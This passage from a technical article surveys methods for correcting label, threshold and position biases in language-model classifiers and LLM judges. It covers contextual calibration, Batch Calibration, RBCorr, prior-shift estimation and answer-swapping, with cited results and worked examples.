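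The gains from correction varied widely. When the largest GPT-3 model sorted texts into 14 topics without worked examples, its accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same model stayed at 57.8%. The choice of probe also mattered. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the probe, 79.0% with the three-probe average and 79.4% with "the man." Every probe Zhao and colleagues tried gave higher accuracy than no correction, but a developer cannot tell which one is best without labelled data.

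They also tried subtracting the probe's probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two options, the verdict is the same either way, because "Yes" wins exactly when its probability is higher than it was for the probe. With three or more options, the two methods can give different verdicts, and division worked better for classification.

Worked examples in the prompt can also shift a judge's verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether answers about video clips matched reference answers. They held the answers fixed and varied the four graded examples in the judge's prompt. Human annotators, with another model settling their disagreements, accepted 56.5% of 200 answers. The judge accepted about 55% when its examples were two acceptances and two rejections, but 86.0% when three were acceptances. In the latter case, it wrongly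 accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. With three rejections and one acceptance, it accepted 58.0%, close to the balanced result. A second dataset showed the same one-sided pattern. The evidence is thin, since only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance and it also contained a different mix of question types.

A probe placed after the same examples should detect a shift like this. Ahmad and colleagues name contextual calibration among the matching remedies but did not test it. Even perfectly correcting the acceptance rate would leave the judge weak, because its agreement with people beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.17 to 0.36 across their tests, compared with about 0.69 between the two annotators.

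### Random words from the task

Using "N/A" as the input can miss a bias that comes from the subject matter. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reports that GPT-J, an older open model, had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words, but put 95% on "hate" when the words came from the tweets it was supposed to classify. The tweets were split almost evenly between the two labels.

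The paper's remedy, domain-context calibration, changes only the probe:

1. Pool the words from a set of unlabelled texts for the task, and calculate the average length of a text.
2. Draw that many words at random and put them in the prompt as if they were a text.
3. Read the label probabilities, repeat until there are 20 random texts, and average.
4. Divide the probabilities for each real text by these averages.

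About 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a good estimate. On three tweet-classification tasks, GPT-3 with eight examples had a macro-F1 score of 47.4 uncorrected, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives each label equal weight. For GPT-J without examples, contextual calibration lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration, which uses random words from tweets, raised it to 65.9.

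However, shuffled words carry more content than "N/A", because an insult is some evidence of hate even out of context. If nearly all the tweets in the pool were hateful, the random texts would be full of insults, and dividing by their label probabilities would remove a justified preference for the hateful label. The method therefore depends to some extent on the mix of texts in the pool, whereas using "N/A" does not.

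### Is the probe really empty?

Both methods need a probe that favours no verdict, but "N/A" often favours one. On film and product reviews, correcting GPT-J with "N/A" left it biased towards "positive", and a longer string of "N/A" increased the bias. This is probably because the model associates "N/A" with slightly negative sentiment, so dividing by the probabilities it produces for "N/A" overcorrects. Random English words did not have this effect.

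Prompts with two slots cause a more serious problem. *Batch Calibration* describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both slots, PaLM 2 leaned towards "entailment", apparently because the two texts were identical. Random words also failed on this task, and the paper suggests that the model may have found accidental links between them. Most judge prompts have at least two slots, one for the question and one for the answer, and some have another for a reference answer.

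The problem doesn't affect every sentence-pair task. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, used an empty string as the probe for FlanT5, a small model trained to follow instructions. They averaged accuracy over many prompts and label words, and compared the probe with the best fixed weights they could find using the right answers:

| Task | Uncorrected | Empty string | Best fixed weights |
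|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.4% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 45.2% | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 65.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% |

In theory, the weights should come from the model's average probabilities over real inputs, and the empty string only approximates that average. The approximation was good here, even on the two tasks with sentence pairs, although FlanT5 had already trained on similar tasks.

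Bhatt and Ivanova found mixed results when they applied contextual calibration to a newer model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model gained between 6.6 and 11.8 points on every two- and three-option task but lost between 9.5 and 14.0 points on four-option exam questions. The harm was clearest on the social-science questions, where the model's answer shares were almost even at first (a total variation distance of 0.038) and the correction raised the distance to 0.386. The version trained to follow instructions lost at most 1.7 points on exam questions.

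Inputs without content are harder to use for yes-or-no judging than for film reviews, because "N/A" or a string of random words is a bad answer to nearly any question, and a good judge should reject it. Suppose an unbiased judge gives "N/A" a 5% probability of being correct. Contextual calibration would treat this as a default preference for "No" and add 2.94 to the log-odds of "Yes" for every answer. An answer that the judge had rightly given 10% would rise to 68% and be accepted. Comparing two empty answers is a fairer test, because neither is better than the other.

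### When one shift is enough

Even with an empty probe, the judge may not combine its default preference with the evidence by multiplying them. Imagine a judge that ignores the answer and says "Yes" 30% of the time, and otherwise follows the evidence. If the evidence gives "Yes" a 5% probability, the judge gives it 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 33.5%. For an empty input, where the evidence gives "Yes" 50%, the judge gives it 65%. Dividing the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" by their values for the empty input, then rescaling them to sum to 1, gives "Yes" 21% instead of the correct 5%.

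Comparing an answer with the probe still gives the correct verdict every time, because this judge gives more than 65% to any answer with evidence above 50%. For a two-option verdict, multiplication is a stronger assumption than necessary. It is enough that more evidence for "Yes" always raises the probability of "Yes", that the distortion is the same for every answer, and that the probe sits exactly at the balance point. That assumption matters when the developer needs accurate probabilities or has more than two options.

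*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports a distortion that both rescales and shifts the margin between options. In LLaVA, a model that reads images and text, irrelevant text changed this margin from *m* to roughly *am* + *b*. Subtracting *b* and dividing by *a* recovered the model's original decisions on new data, and partly recovered them on other datasets. If *a* is positive, subtracting *b* is enough to restore a two-option verdict, and dividing by *a* only corrects the confidence.

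Whether every answer needs the same shift is a harder question. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, studied when adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's logits works as well as the best correction computed afresh for each context. A fixed set is enough if the ideal correction for token *y* in context *x* has the form

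ideal correction(x, y) = δ(y) + c(x)

The term *c*(*x*) can vary freely, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the differences between the tokens' ideal corrections must stay the same in every context. For a yes-or-no judge, the ideal correction for "Yes" minus the ideal correction for "No" must be the same for every answer.

They also show that if the ideal corrections differ from the fixed pattern by a distance of at most ε, the average reward falls short of the ideal by at most *R*ε√(*T*/8), where *R* is the range of the reward and *T* is the number of tokens generated. For example, a judge might output a single token and earn a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If the fixed shift is off by at most 0.5 in log-odds for any answer, ε is 0.35, and the judge loses at most 12.5 percentage points of expected accuracy when it samples its verdicts.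 A judge that always outputs its more probable verdict has no such guarantee, because a small error can flip every answer near the threshold.

Cohen and colleagues used a fixed set of numbers to raise Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. The numbers mainly made the model more likely to lay out its answers tidily and finish promptly, and less likely to digress. They could not supply a missing step in a proof, because they were the same for every problem.

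There is some evidence that the right shift varies between items. In the GPT-J experiments, long random texts worked better as probes for long inputs, and short ones for short inputs. Chatbot answers vary a lot in length, so a probe of average length will fit many of them poorly. Grouping answers by length and estimating a shift for each group could fix this with little extra work, though it needs testing.

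A shift estimated in one setting is also unlikely to work in another. Bhatt and Ivanova transferred their shifts between datasets, models and prompts, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10% of those between models or between prompts. Their shifts came from averages of real responses, but a probe estimate has the same problem.

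### A moved threshold

With two options, all these corrections work by setting a threshold on the log-odds. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, write each one as a rule that outputs "positive" when the log-odds exceed a reference point *c*. Contextual calibration sets *c* to the log-odds for "N/A" and similar probes, and domain-context calibration sets it to the log-odds for random task words. Neither changes how the judge ranks the answers.

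This helps only if the ranking contains information. Here are the log-odds of "Yes" from two imaginary judges, both of which say "Yes" to everything:

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Good | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Bad | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Subtracting 1.5 makes the first judge right about all four answers. The second judge now outputs "Yes" twice and "No" twice, which are the correct proportions, but its accuracy is still 50%. No other threshold would raise its accuracy, because its log-odds are unrelated to quality.

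A ranking can even be reversed. Gundem and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is right 30% of the time. Moving the threshold raises its accuracy to 50% at most, but also multiplying the log-odds by a negative number raises it to 80%. They saw a similar effect when Qwen2-7B sorted film reviews into five levels of sentiment. Accuracy was 24% uncorrected, 25% with shifts alone, and 44% when they also fitted a multiplier for each level. Fitting the multipliers requires known answers, which they took from the worked examples already in the prompt.

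Experiments can partly show how often the log-odds contain no information. Guo and Yuan tested five open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Three were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The models saw balanced examples and then labelled sentences, using 20 different pairs of label words. With some pairs, a model gave every sentence the same label. All five models always chose "circle" over "square". Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 always chose "yes" over "no", but when the labels were "correct" and "wrong", Llama-3 chose "correct" 78% of the time and Qwen3.5 51%. A developer whose judge always answers "yes" could try other verdict words before applying any correction.

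With eight examples in the prompt, 45 of the 86 tested combinations of model and label pair collapsed in this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 and broke 2 of the other 41. Domain-context calibration also repaired 16, including 15 that contextual calibration repaired.

Many failures occurred because the probe showed only part of the lean. Suppose a judge's log-odds average 4.0 on real answers but are only 1.5 on "N/A". Subtracting 1.5 leaves an average of 2.5, and the judge still says "Yes" almost every time. For the 38 most severe cases, Guo and Yuan divided the size of the probe's lean by that of the average lean on real inputs. Contextual calibration never worked when this ratio was below 0.55 (18 cases) and worked in four of the five cases at 0.8 or above. The ratio requires no labels, so a developer can calculate it before relying on a probe. It is most useful for a judge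 that gives nearly everything the same verdict, because an average lean on ordinary answers may reflect their quality.

Replacing the probe with the average log-odds of the real inputs balanced the labels in all 45 collapsed cases but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the log-odds contained no information about the sentence after the average was removed. The balanced labels made these cases look corrected, and only a check against known answers could show that their accuracy was still at chance.

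## Estimating the default preference from past responses

Once a judge has graded a few hundred answers, its earlier outputs can take the place of the empty input. The developer averages the log-probability of each option over those past items and subtracts the average from each new item. For past items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and option *y*:

m(y) = (1/n) Σ log P(y | xᵢ)

corrected score = log P(y | x) − m(y)

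The verdict is the option with the highest corrected score. For a yes-or-no judge, the correction subtracts the average log-odds of "Yes" across past answers from the log-odds for the new answer. If the past average is 1.5, a new answer passes only if its log-odds are above 1.5.

The correction requires no extra calls and no truly empty text. But real answers have content, and under the multiplicative model behind the probe methods, each log-odds is the judge's bias plus the evidence from the answer. The average log-odds therefore equals the bias only if the evidence for "Yes" and "No" cancels out over the past answers.

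### Batch Calibration

*Batch Calibration* introduced the method in 2023 for text classification. It can compute the average once, after the model has processed every item, or update it as batches arrive. After *n* earlier batches, the update is

new average = n/(n+1) × old average + 1/(n+1) × latest batch's average

If three batches have average log-odds of 1.2, 2.0 and 1.0, the running average goes from 1.2 to 1.6 to 1.4. A judge using this average as its threshold would accept an answer with log-odds of 1.5 in the first batch, reject the same answer in the second and accept it again in the third. The paper's main accuracy figures come from the version that waits for all the items, so they don't measure this effect.

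The tests used PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023, on 13 tasks with one worked example per label in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small version and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. Both probe methods had lowered the small version's average, to 62.4% for contextual calibration and 65.0% for domain-context calibration. The large version's accuracy rose from 64.7% to 87.9% in deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the task where "N/A" in both slots had skewed the model's answers. About ten unlabelled items were enough for most of the improvement.

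The correction lowered scores on some tasks. The large model lost 2.8 points on MRPC and 3.0 on QQP, which both test whether two texts mean the same thing. Without worked examples, the small model fell from 85.7% to 67.9% on CB, a three-option test with only 56 items. All three tests have an uneven mix of right answers. About two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, only about 37% of QQP's are, and few of CB's items are "neutral". An uneven mix doesn't always do harm, since the small model gained 7.6 points on QQP and 32.5 on CB when it had worked examples, probably because its initial bias was larger than the error that the correction introduced.

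The paper also has a version for developers with some labelled data, which multiplies the average by a strength γ, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction), before subtracting it. Choosing γ with 128 labelled items per option raised the small model's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. The labels helped almost only on tasks where the right answers were unevenly split between the options. CB gained 8.9 points, MRPC 5.7 and QQP 2.0, while the other ten tasks lost 0.3 points on average.

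### RBCorr and the balanced estimation set

Bhatt and Ivanova handle an uneven distribution of correct answers by choosing which past items to average. Their method, RBCorr, uses an answer key to draw an estimation set in which each option is correct equally often. It then averages each option's log-probability over that set and subtracts this average from the option's log-probability on all other items.

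They tested 12 open-weight models, two sizes each from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, with a base version and an instruction-trained version of each size. Of the ten datasets, four had yes-or-no questions, two had three options (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither) and four had exam questions with four options. They repeated the correction with 100 randomly drawn estimation sets of each size (20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 questions). Accuracy hardly improved beyond 100 questions.

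If log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 2 among questions with the same right answer, the average over a balanced set of 20 questions is typically off by 0.45. The error falls to 0.20 with 100 questions and 0.06 with 1,000. Few verdicts have log-odds within 0.20 of the threshold, so an error of that size would change few of them.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhatt and Ivanova compared RBCorr with contextual calibration and Batch Calibration. Averaged over the datasets of each type, accuracy changed by these numbers of points:

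| Questions | Version | Contextual calibration | Batch Calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Base | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Yes or no | Instruction-trained | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Three options | Base | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Three options | Instruction-trained | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Four options | Base | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Four options | Instruction-trained | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

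RBCorr's largest gain was on a reading-comprehension dataset, where it raised the base model's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. Before correction, the model had given the same reply to 91% of the questions.

The exam questions had less bias, and removing it barely improved accuracy. For science and technology questions, the base model's total variation distance fell from 0.146 to 0.038, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. This is probably because the model often didn't know the answer, so the correction moved guesses from one letter to another and lost about as many correct guesses as it gained.

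More biased models can still benefit. On the same kind of exam questions, RBCorr cut the older Llama-2-7B's spread in recall by 78% and raised its accuracy by a relative 12.4%. PriDe, which estimates the letter preference by reordering the options, did almost as well. For the chat version, RBCorr removed more of the bias than PriDe (53% against 41%), but PriDe raised accuracy more (9.6% against 2.5%).

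RBCorr only slightly outperforms Batch Calibration, but the test favored Batch Calibration. Batch Calibration's plain average assumes that each answer is correct equally often, which was true in all ten datasets. RBCorr uses an answer key to ensure this balance, and these results don't show how much the key would help on uneven data.

### From answering questions to judging

These experiments measured question answering, but some of the questions are close to judging tasks. To answer "Is 7 minus 9 equal to 4?", the model has to grade a proposed answer, as a yes-or-no judge does with longer texts. The arithmetic of the correction is the same in both cases.

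The gain will probably be smaller when models judge chatbot answers. Developers usually choose instruction-trained models as judges, and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points on yes-or-no questions, compared with 14.0 for the base version. Chatbot answers also vary more in length and style, so a single shift will probably fit them less well. The direction of the bias may differ too. Bhatt and Ivanova's models leaned towards "No", whereas *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes judges that accept nearly all good answers but often fail to reject bad ones.

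*TriCalRAG* reports less favourable results on a task closer to judging. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small had to decide whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly, and exactly half of the extracts did. A set-up counted as degenerate if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts. Of the 24 set-ups, 11 were degenerate before correction, 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after Batch Calibration. In eight set-ups, the prompt included three similar, correctly labelled extracts, and none of these was degenerate before correction. The models' preference for one answer therefore seems to have depended on what they knew about the logs.

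A judge can remain lopsided after the subtraction because corrected log-odds that average zero aren't necessarily split evenly between positive and negative. If 88 of 100 extracts have log-odds of 2 and the other 12 have −3, the average is 1.4. Subtracting it leaves the 88 at 0.6, so the model still flags them.

For closed models that don't return log-probabilities, Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating the bias from repeated sampled replies, which they expect to be less precise. The developer has to smooth the counts, for example by adding half a reply to each option, because ten "Yes" replies out of ten imply infinite log-odds, and one such item would make the average unusable.

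### When most of the answers are good

Take a judge that is right about every one of 100 answers, 90 of them good and 10 bad. The average log-odds are (45 × 3 + 45 × 1 − 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.6, and subtracting them does this:

| Answers | Log-odds of "Yes" | After subtracting 1.6 | Verdict after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 good | +3 | +1.4 | Yes, right |
| 45 good | +1 | −0.6 | No, wrong |
| 10 bad | −2 | −3.6 | No, right |

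Accuracy falls from 100% to 55% because the correction treats the quality of the answers as bias, though the judge had none. Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds doesn't fix this. The average probability of "Yes" is 77%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.2, still above the weaker good answers' log-odds of 1.0.

The corrected verdicts also don't depend on how biased the judge is. If a bias added 2.5 to every log-odds, the judge would also accept the bad answers and be right 90% of the time. The average would rise to 4.1, and subtracting it would produce the same corrected verdicts as before, with 55% accuracy. On this mix of answers, the correction helps only a judge that is less than 55% accurate without it.

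The 55% also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for evaluating judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not depend on that mix. By that measure the corrected judge scores 75%, because it now accepts half of the good answers and still rejects all the bad ones.

Correcting each system's answers with their own average can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the 100 answers above come from one chatbot, and a weaker one produces 30 good answers at +3, 30 good ones at +1 and 40 bad ones at −2, for an average of 0.4. After the correction, the judge accepts 45% of the stronger chatbot's answers and 60% of the weaker one's. Using the same shift for both would avoid this reversal.

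Labels in evaluation data are often unevenly distributed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, note that human raters gave 86.7% of the summaries in one standard test the top mark for consistency. In the second dataset of Ahmad and colleagues, people accepted 63.5% of the answers, and a judge whose prompt had balanced examples accepted 61.5% or 66.0%, depending on the examples. Moving the judge's acceptance rate towards 50% would have made it too strict. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes a related correction, lists the assumption that labels are evenly distributed as its main limitation and notes that earlier methods make the same assumption.

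Collecting more unlabelled answers won't show whether a judge is lenient. Average log-odds of 1.6 can come from a fair judge reading mostly good answers or from a lenient judge reading a mixture of good and bad ones, so telling the two apart requires other information.

When a model chooses between two answers, randomizing their order makes it possible to estimate its position preference from past responses. The first answer is then the better one about half the time, whatever the quality of the answers, so the model's average log-odds of choosing "first" over many pairs mostly reflect position preference. Liu and colleagues make this point in explaining why pairs are easier to correct than ratings, where the true distribution of scores is unknown.

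### Accounting for the mix

Balanced sampling, as in RBCorr, works well in the example. An estimation set with ten good answers, five at each level, and the ten bad ones has an average of 0, so the correction leaves the judge's verdicts all correct. But when only one answer in ten is bad, collecting 50 bad ones means labelling about 500 answers. Writing a right and a wrong answer to each of 50 questions takes less work, and is a good substitute as long as the invented answers resemble the ones the judge will see.

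Using equal numbers of good and bad answers does not guarantee a good threshold. Suppose a judge gives 50 good answers +1, 25 obviously bad ones −5 and 25 subtly bad ones −0.5. With a threshold of zero, all its verdicts are correct. But the −5 scores pull the average down to −0.875, and subtracting that average raises the subtly bad answers to +0.375, so the judge accepts them and its accuracy drops to 75%. A developer who already has labelled answers can avoid this by choosing the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts on them, which here is any value between −0.5 and +1.

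A known base rate is another way out. If audits have established that about 90% of a chatbot's answers are good, the developer can sort new answers by log-odds and accept the top 90%. In the first example this gives 100% accuracy. *Shift Happens* (2021) proves a related result for probabilities: adjusting them to a known overall distribution reduces the loss, whichever individual items turn out to be positive. For squared error, the adjustment adds the same amount *a* to every probability, where *a* is the true share of good answers minus the average predicted probability. The proof is short. With *p* for the predictions and *y* for the true labels (1 or 0),

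average of (p + a − y)² = average of (p − y)² − a²

because the average of *y − p* is *a*. In the example, *a* is 0.90 − 0.77 = 0.13, and the average squared error falls from 0.035 to 0.018. Some adjusted "probabilities" exceed 1, which the paper acknowledges as a defect. The guarantee also requires the exact share for the answers at hand. Last month's rate is only an estimate of it, and it can mislead badly if the chatbot has changed.

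Even knowing the right distribution of scores may not be enough to correct a judge. Liu and colleagues rescaled a judge's ratings using the distribution of human scores instead of assuming that every score was equally common. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries. They conclude that the judge and the human raters had different standards for what deserves a given score, which no adjustment of the overall distribution can reconcile.

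When the base rate is unknown, prior-shift methods try to estimate it from the judge's own probabilities. The standard one comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It starts from a classifier whose probabilities are correct for one mix of classes, such as half good and half bad, and applies it to data with another mix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets out the steps, which for a yes-or-no judge are:

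1. Start with the old share of good answers, θ₀, as the current estimate θ.
2. Add log(θ / (1 − θ)) − log(θ₀ / (1 − θ₀)) to the log-odds of every new answer.
3. Convert the results to probabilities and take their average as the new θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the original log-odds, until θ stops changing.

Batch Calibration treats a high average probability of "Yes" as a sign that the judge is lenient and raises the threshold, whereas Saerens and colleagues' method treats it as a sign that most answers are good and lowers the threshold.

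On the 100 answers in the table, the method overestimates the share of good answers. Its estimate starts at 50%, moves to 77%, 88%, 93% and 95%, and keeps climbing towards 100%. The judge then accepts every answer, including the ten bad ones, so its accuracy is 90%. This happens because the judge's probabilities are not calibrated. It gave the bad answers a 12% chance of being good, although none of them were, and the method treats that 12% as accurate, which pushes the estimate too high when most answers are good. If the judge were more confident, with all its log-odds twice as large, the estimate would settle at 91%, close to the true 90%, and every verdict would be right.

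*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) identifies the same weakness in modern neural networks and reports that the method performs very well after suitable calibration. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) takes the starting share from calibrated predictions on labelled data. The method therefore needs labels after all, and a language-model judge needs them more than most classifiers do because it has no training set of good and bad answers in known proportions. The method also assumes that only the proportions of good and bad answers have changed, not what each looks like, which is false if a new chatbot version makes a new kind of mistake.

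### When the model or the prompt changes

Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that a system could store its averages for each prompt and question type and apply them to new questions as they arrive. But in their transfer tests, most shifts reused from another setting gave less than 80% of the benefit of a fresh estimate. Each shift came from 500 questions, and each test changed only the model, the prompt or the dataset.

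| What changed | Transfers tested | Successful | Average accuracy change, all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, within a family | 1,008 | 10.42% | −0.06 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.42% | −0.02 points |
| Dataset, with the same number of options | 912 | 21.93% | +1.30 points |

The success rates somewhat understate how well transfer works. Nearly half of the transfers involved four-option exam questions, where a fresh correction often gained almost nothing, so whether a borrowed shift kept 80% of that gain was largely luck. The averages avoid this problem but are still discouraging. Shifts borrowed from another model or prompt left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased the bias, by 0.03 and 0.01 respectively in total variation distance. Shifts borrowed from another dataset helped somewhat on average. A shift that worked from one setting to another could also fail in the reverse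 direction.

These tests are relevant to ordinary upgrades because they covered models of the same family. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how much a bias can vary between judges. When they swapped the two answers in a pair, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32.0% of the time, while four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 did so between 11.7% and 14.7% of the time. A correction for one MiniMax release may still not suit the next, because two judges can change their verdicts equally often while favouring opposite positions. The prompt can matter as much as the model, as the effect of the graded examples in Ahmad and colleagues' prompts showed.

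A running average makes the problem worse because it gives all past batches equal weight. Suppose a judge leaned towards "Yes" by 1.5 for 50 batches, and its provider then replaced it with an unbiased version under the same name. Ten batches later, the running average would still be 1.25, and correcting for that old bias would make the new judge reject good answers. The developer should restart the average whenever the model or prompt is known to have changed. Averaging only recent batches is safer when updates are unannounced.

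Storing the estimation questions and their labels is better than storing the shift itself. When the judge changes, the developer can compute a new correction with one call on each of the same 100 balanced items. Reusing the items also shows whether the judge itself has changed, whereas a jump in the average over live traffic could equally come from better or worse answers.

The history should record log-odds and failed replies as well as verdicts. In one of Yang, Hou and Yang's experiments, the software entered "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first reply, and did not record how often this happened. Ahmad and colleagues' software counted unreadable replies as rejections. A correction computed from such verdicts would subtract a preference for "A" or "No" that came from the software rather than the judge.

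## Removing position and option-letter preference by swapping

A high average over past verdicts can reflect good answers rather than a lenient judge. When the judge chooses between two answers, swapping their order and judging again avoids this problem, because each answer appears once in each position and its quality cancels out. As Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, this requires no human labels because reversing the order of two summaries can't change which one is better, so if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

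### One pair in two orders

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y, and the prompt always labels the first answer "A" and the second "B".

| Order | Probability of "A" | Log-odds of "A" | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Y first | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The judge outputs "A" both times, so its choice flips from X to Y. The simplest correction is to average the last column, which gives X 0.60, so X wins.

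The other way is to split the log-odds into two parts. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this model:

log-odds of the first answer = its score − the other answer's score + b

Here b is the judge's default preference for the first place, including any preference for the letter "A", and s is X's score minus Y's. The table gives s + b = 1.39 and −s + b = 0.41, so b is half the sum, 0.90, and s is half the difference, 0.49. As probabilities, the judge's default preference for "A" is 0.71 and its content preference for X is 0.62.

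With two options, averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds always give the same winner, because X's probabilities average more than one half exactly when its log-odds add up to more than zero. But the two methods differ in how strong they make the preference look. If b were 3 instead of 0.90, the judge would give X a probability of 0.97 in one order and 0.08 in the other. These average 0.52, although the content preference would still be 0.62. Averaging probabilities therefore makes a strongly biased judge look undecided. This matters when a developer uses the probabilities to rank many systems, and Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit a model with one score per system.

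A developer can estimate b without showing any pair twice if the same systems appear in several comparisons. Suppose the judge compares chatbots X and Y, then Y and Z, then Z and X, and its log-odds for the first answer are 1.5, 1.3 and −0.1. The score differences cancel when these are added, so the total of 2.7 is three times b, and b is 0.9. This method assumes that each chatbot has one fixed score, which swapping doesn't require.

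### Averaging the orders or calling a tie

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, gave an early demonstration of averaging. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 compare ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, even though the prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the verdict.

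To correct the bias, they asked the model to explain its judgement before scoring, sampled three replies with the answers in each order, and averaged each answer's six scores. For comparison, they also sampled six replies in a single order. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 60.9% of the questions with one order and 62.5% with both. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains are only one to three questions out of 80, so they are weak evidence for swapping. Explaining first and sampling repeatedly had a larger effect on GPT-4, raising its agreement from 52.7% to 60.9%.

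When a model returns only a verdict, and that verdict flips when the answers are swapped, each answer gets one vote and averaging can't show which one the model prefers. Developers then usually call the pair a tie or drop it. In the worked example, that would discard a real preference for X.

Discarding verdicts that flip when the order is swapped can lose much of the data. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science news articles, after bringing the summaries of each article to nearly the same length. When the judges had to pick a winner, the share of pairs on which they flipped ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). Ranking three summaries of an article requires a consistent winner in all three pairs, and in the worst case only 117 of 800 triples met this requirement. At most 1.7% of the triples that met it were circular, with X beating Y, Y beating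 Z and Z beating X.

It is less clear whether a flip means that two answers are about equally good. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 flipped on 46.3% of the comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT but on only 5.0% of those between Vicuna and Alpaca, a much weaker chatbot, which is consistent with flips marking ties. But the pairs of summaries on which judges flipped were only slightly more similar in meaning than the other pairs, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. The two results are compatible because nearly all the summary pairs were similar in meaning, and such texts can still differ in quality.

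A developer can also let the judge declare a tie. Adding an "Equal" option and a reflection step before the verdict reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65% in the summary experiment. But this measure counts "Equal" in both orders as agreement, so a judge that always answered "Equal" would score perfectly.

### PriDe: estimate once and reuse

Judging every pair twice doubles the compute. PriDe, the method from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, swaps only a sample of items, estimates the judge's letter preference from them, and reuses that estimate on the rest. Like the probe methods, it assumes that the judge's probability of choosing an option is proportional to its preference for the letter times its support for the answer under that letter.

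Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If each answer appears once under each letter, every letter has the same average support, and any difference between the letters' average log-probabilities comes from the preference alone. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of items and show each one in several arrangements, so that every answer appears once under every letter. A pair needs two arrangements and a four-option question needs four.
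2. For each sampled item, average the log-probability of each letter and convert the averages into probabilities. The worked pair gives 0.71 for "A" and 0.29 for "B".
3. Average these probabilities over the sample.
4. Judge every other item once, divide each letter's probability by its average from step 3, and rescale.

If the sample average is also 0.71 and the judge gives "A" 0.65 on a new pair, the verdict changes to "B". The sampled items don't need this step, because averaging their arrangements already corrects them.

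Unlike the average in Batch Calibration, this estimate doesn't depend on which position the better answers are in. Even if the first answer were better in every sampled pair, swapping would still cancel the advantage it gets from being first.

In tests of 20 models on exam-style questions, PriDe's estimates were stable whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the questions. When few model calls were available, PriDe also removed more bias than using the same number of calls to reorder the options in some questions and leaving the rest uncorrected. It mostly changed answers the model was unsure about, usually to the model's second choice. Estimates from one subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different, so the study recommends making a new estimate when the subject changes.

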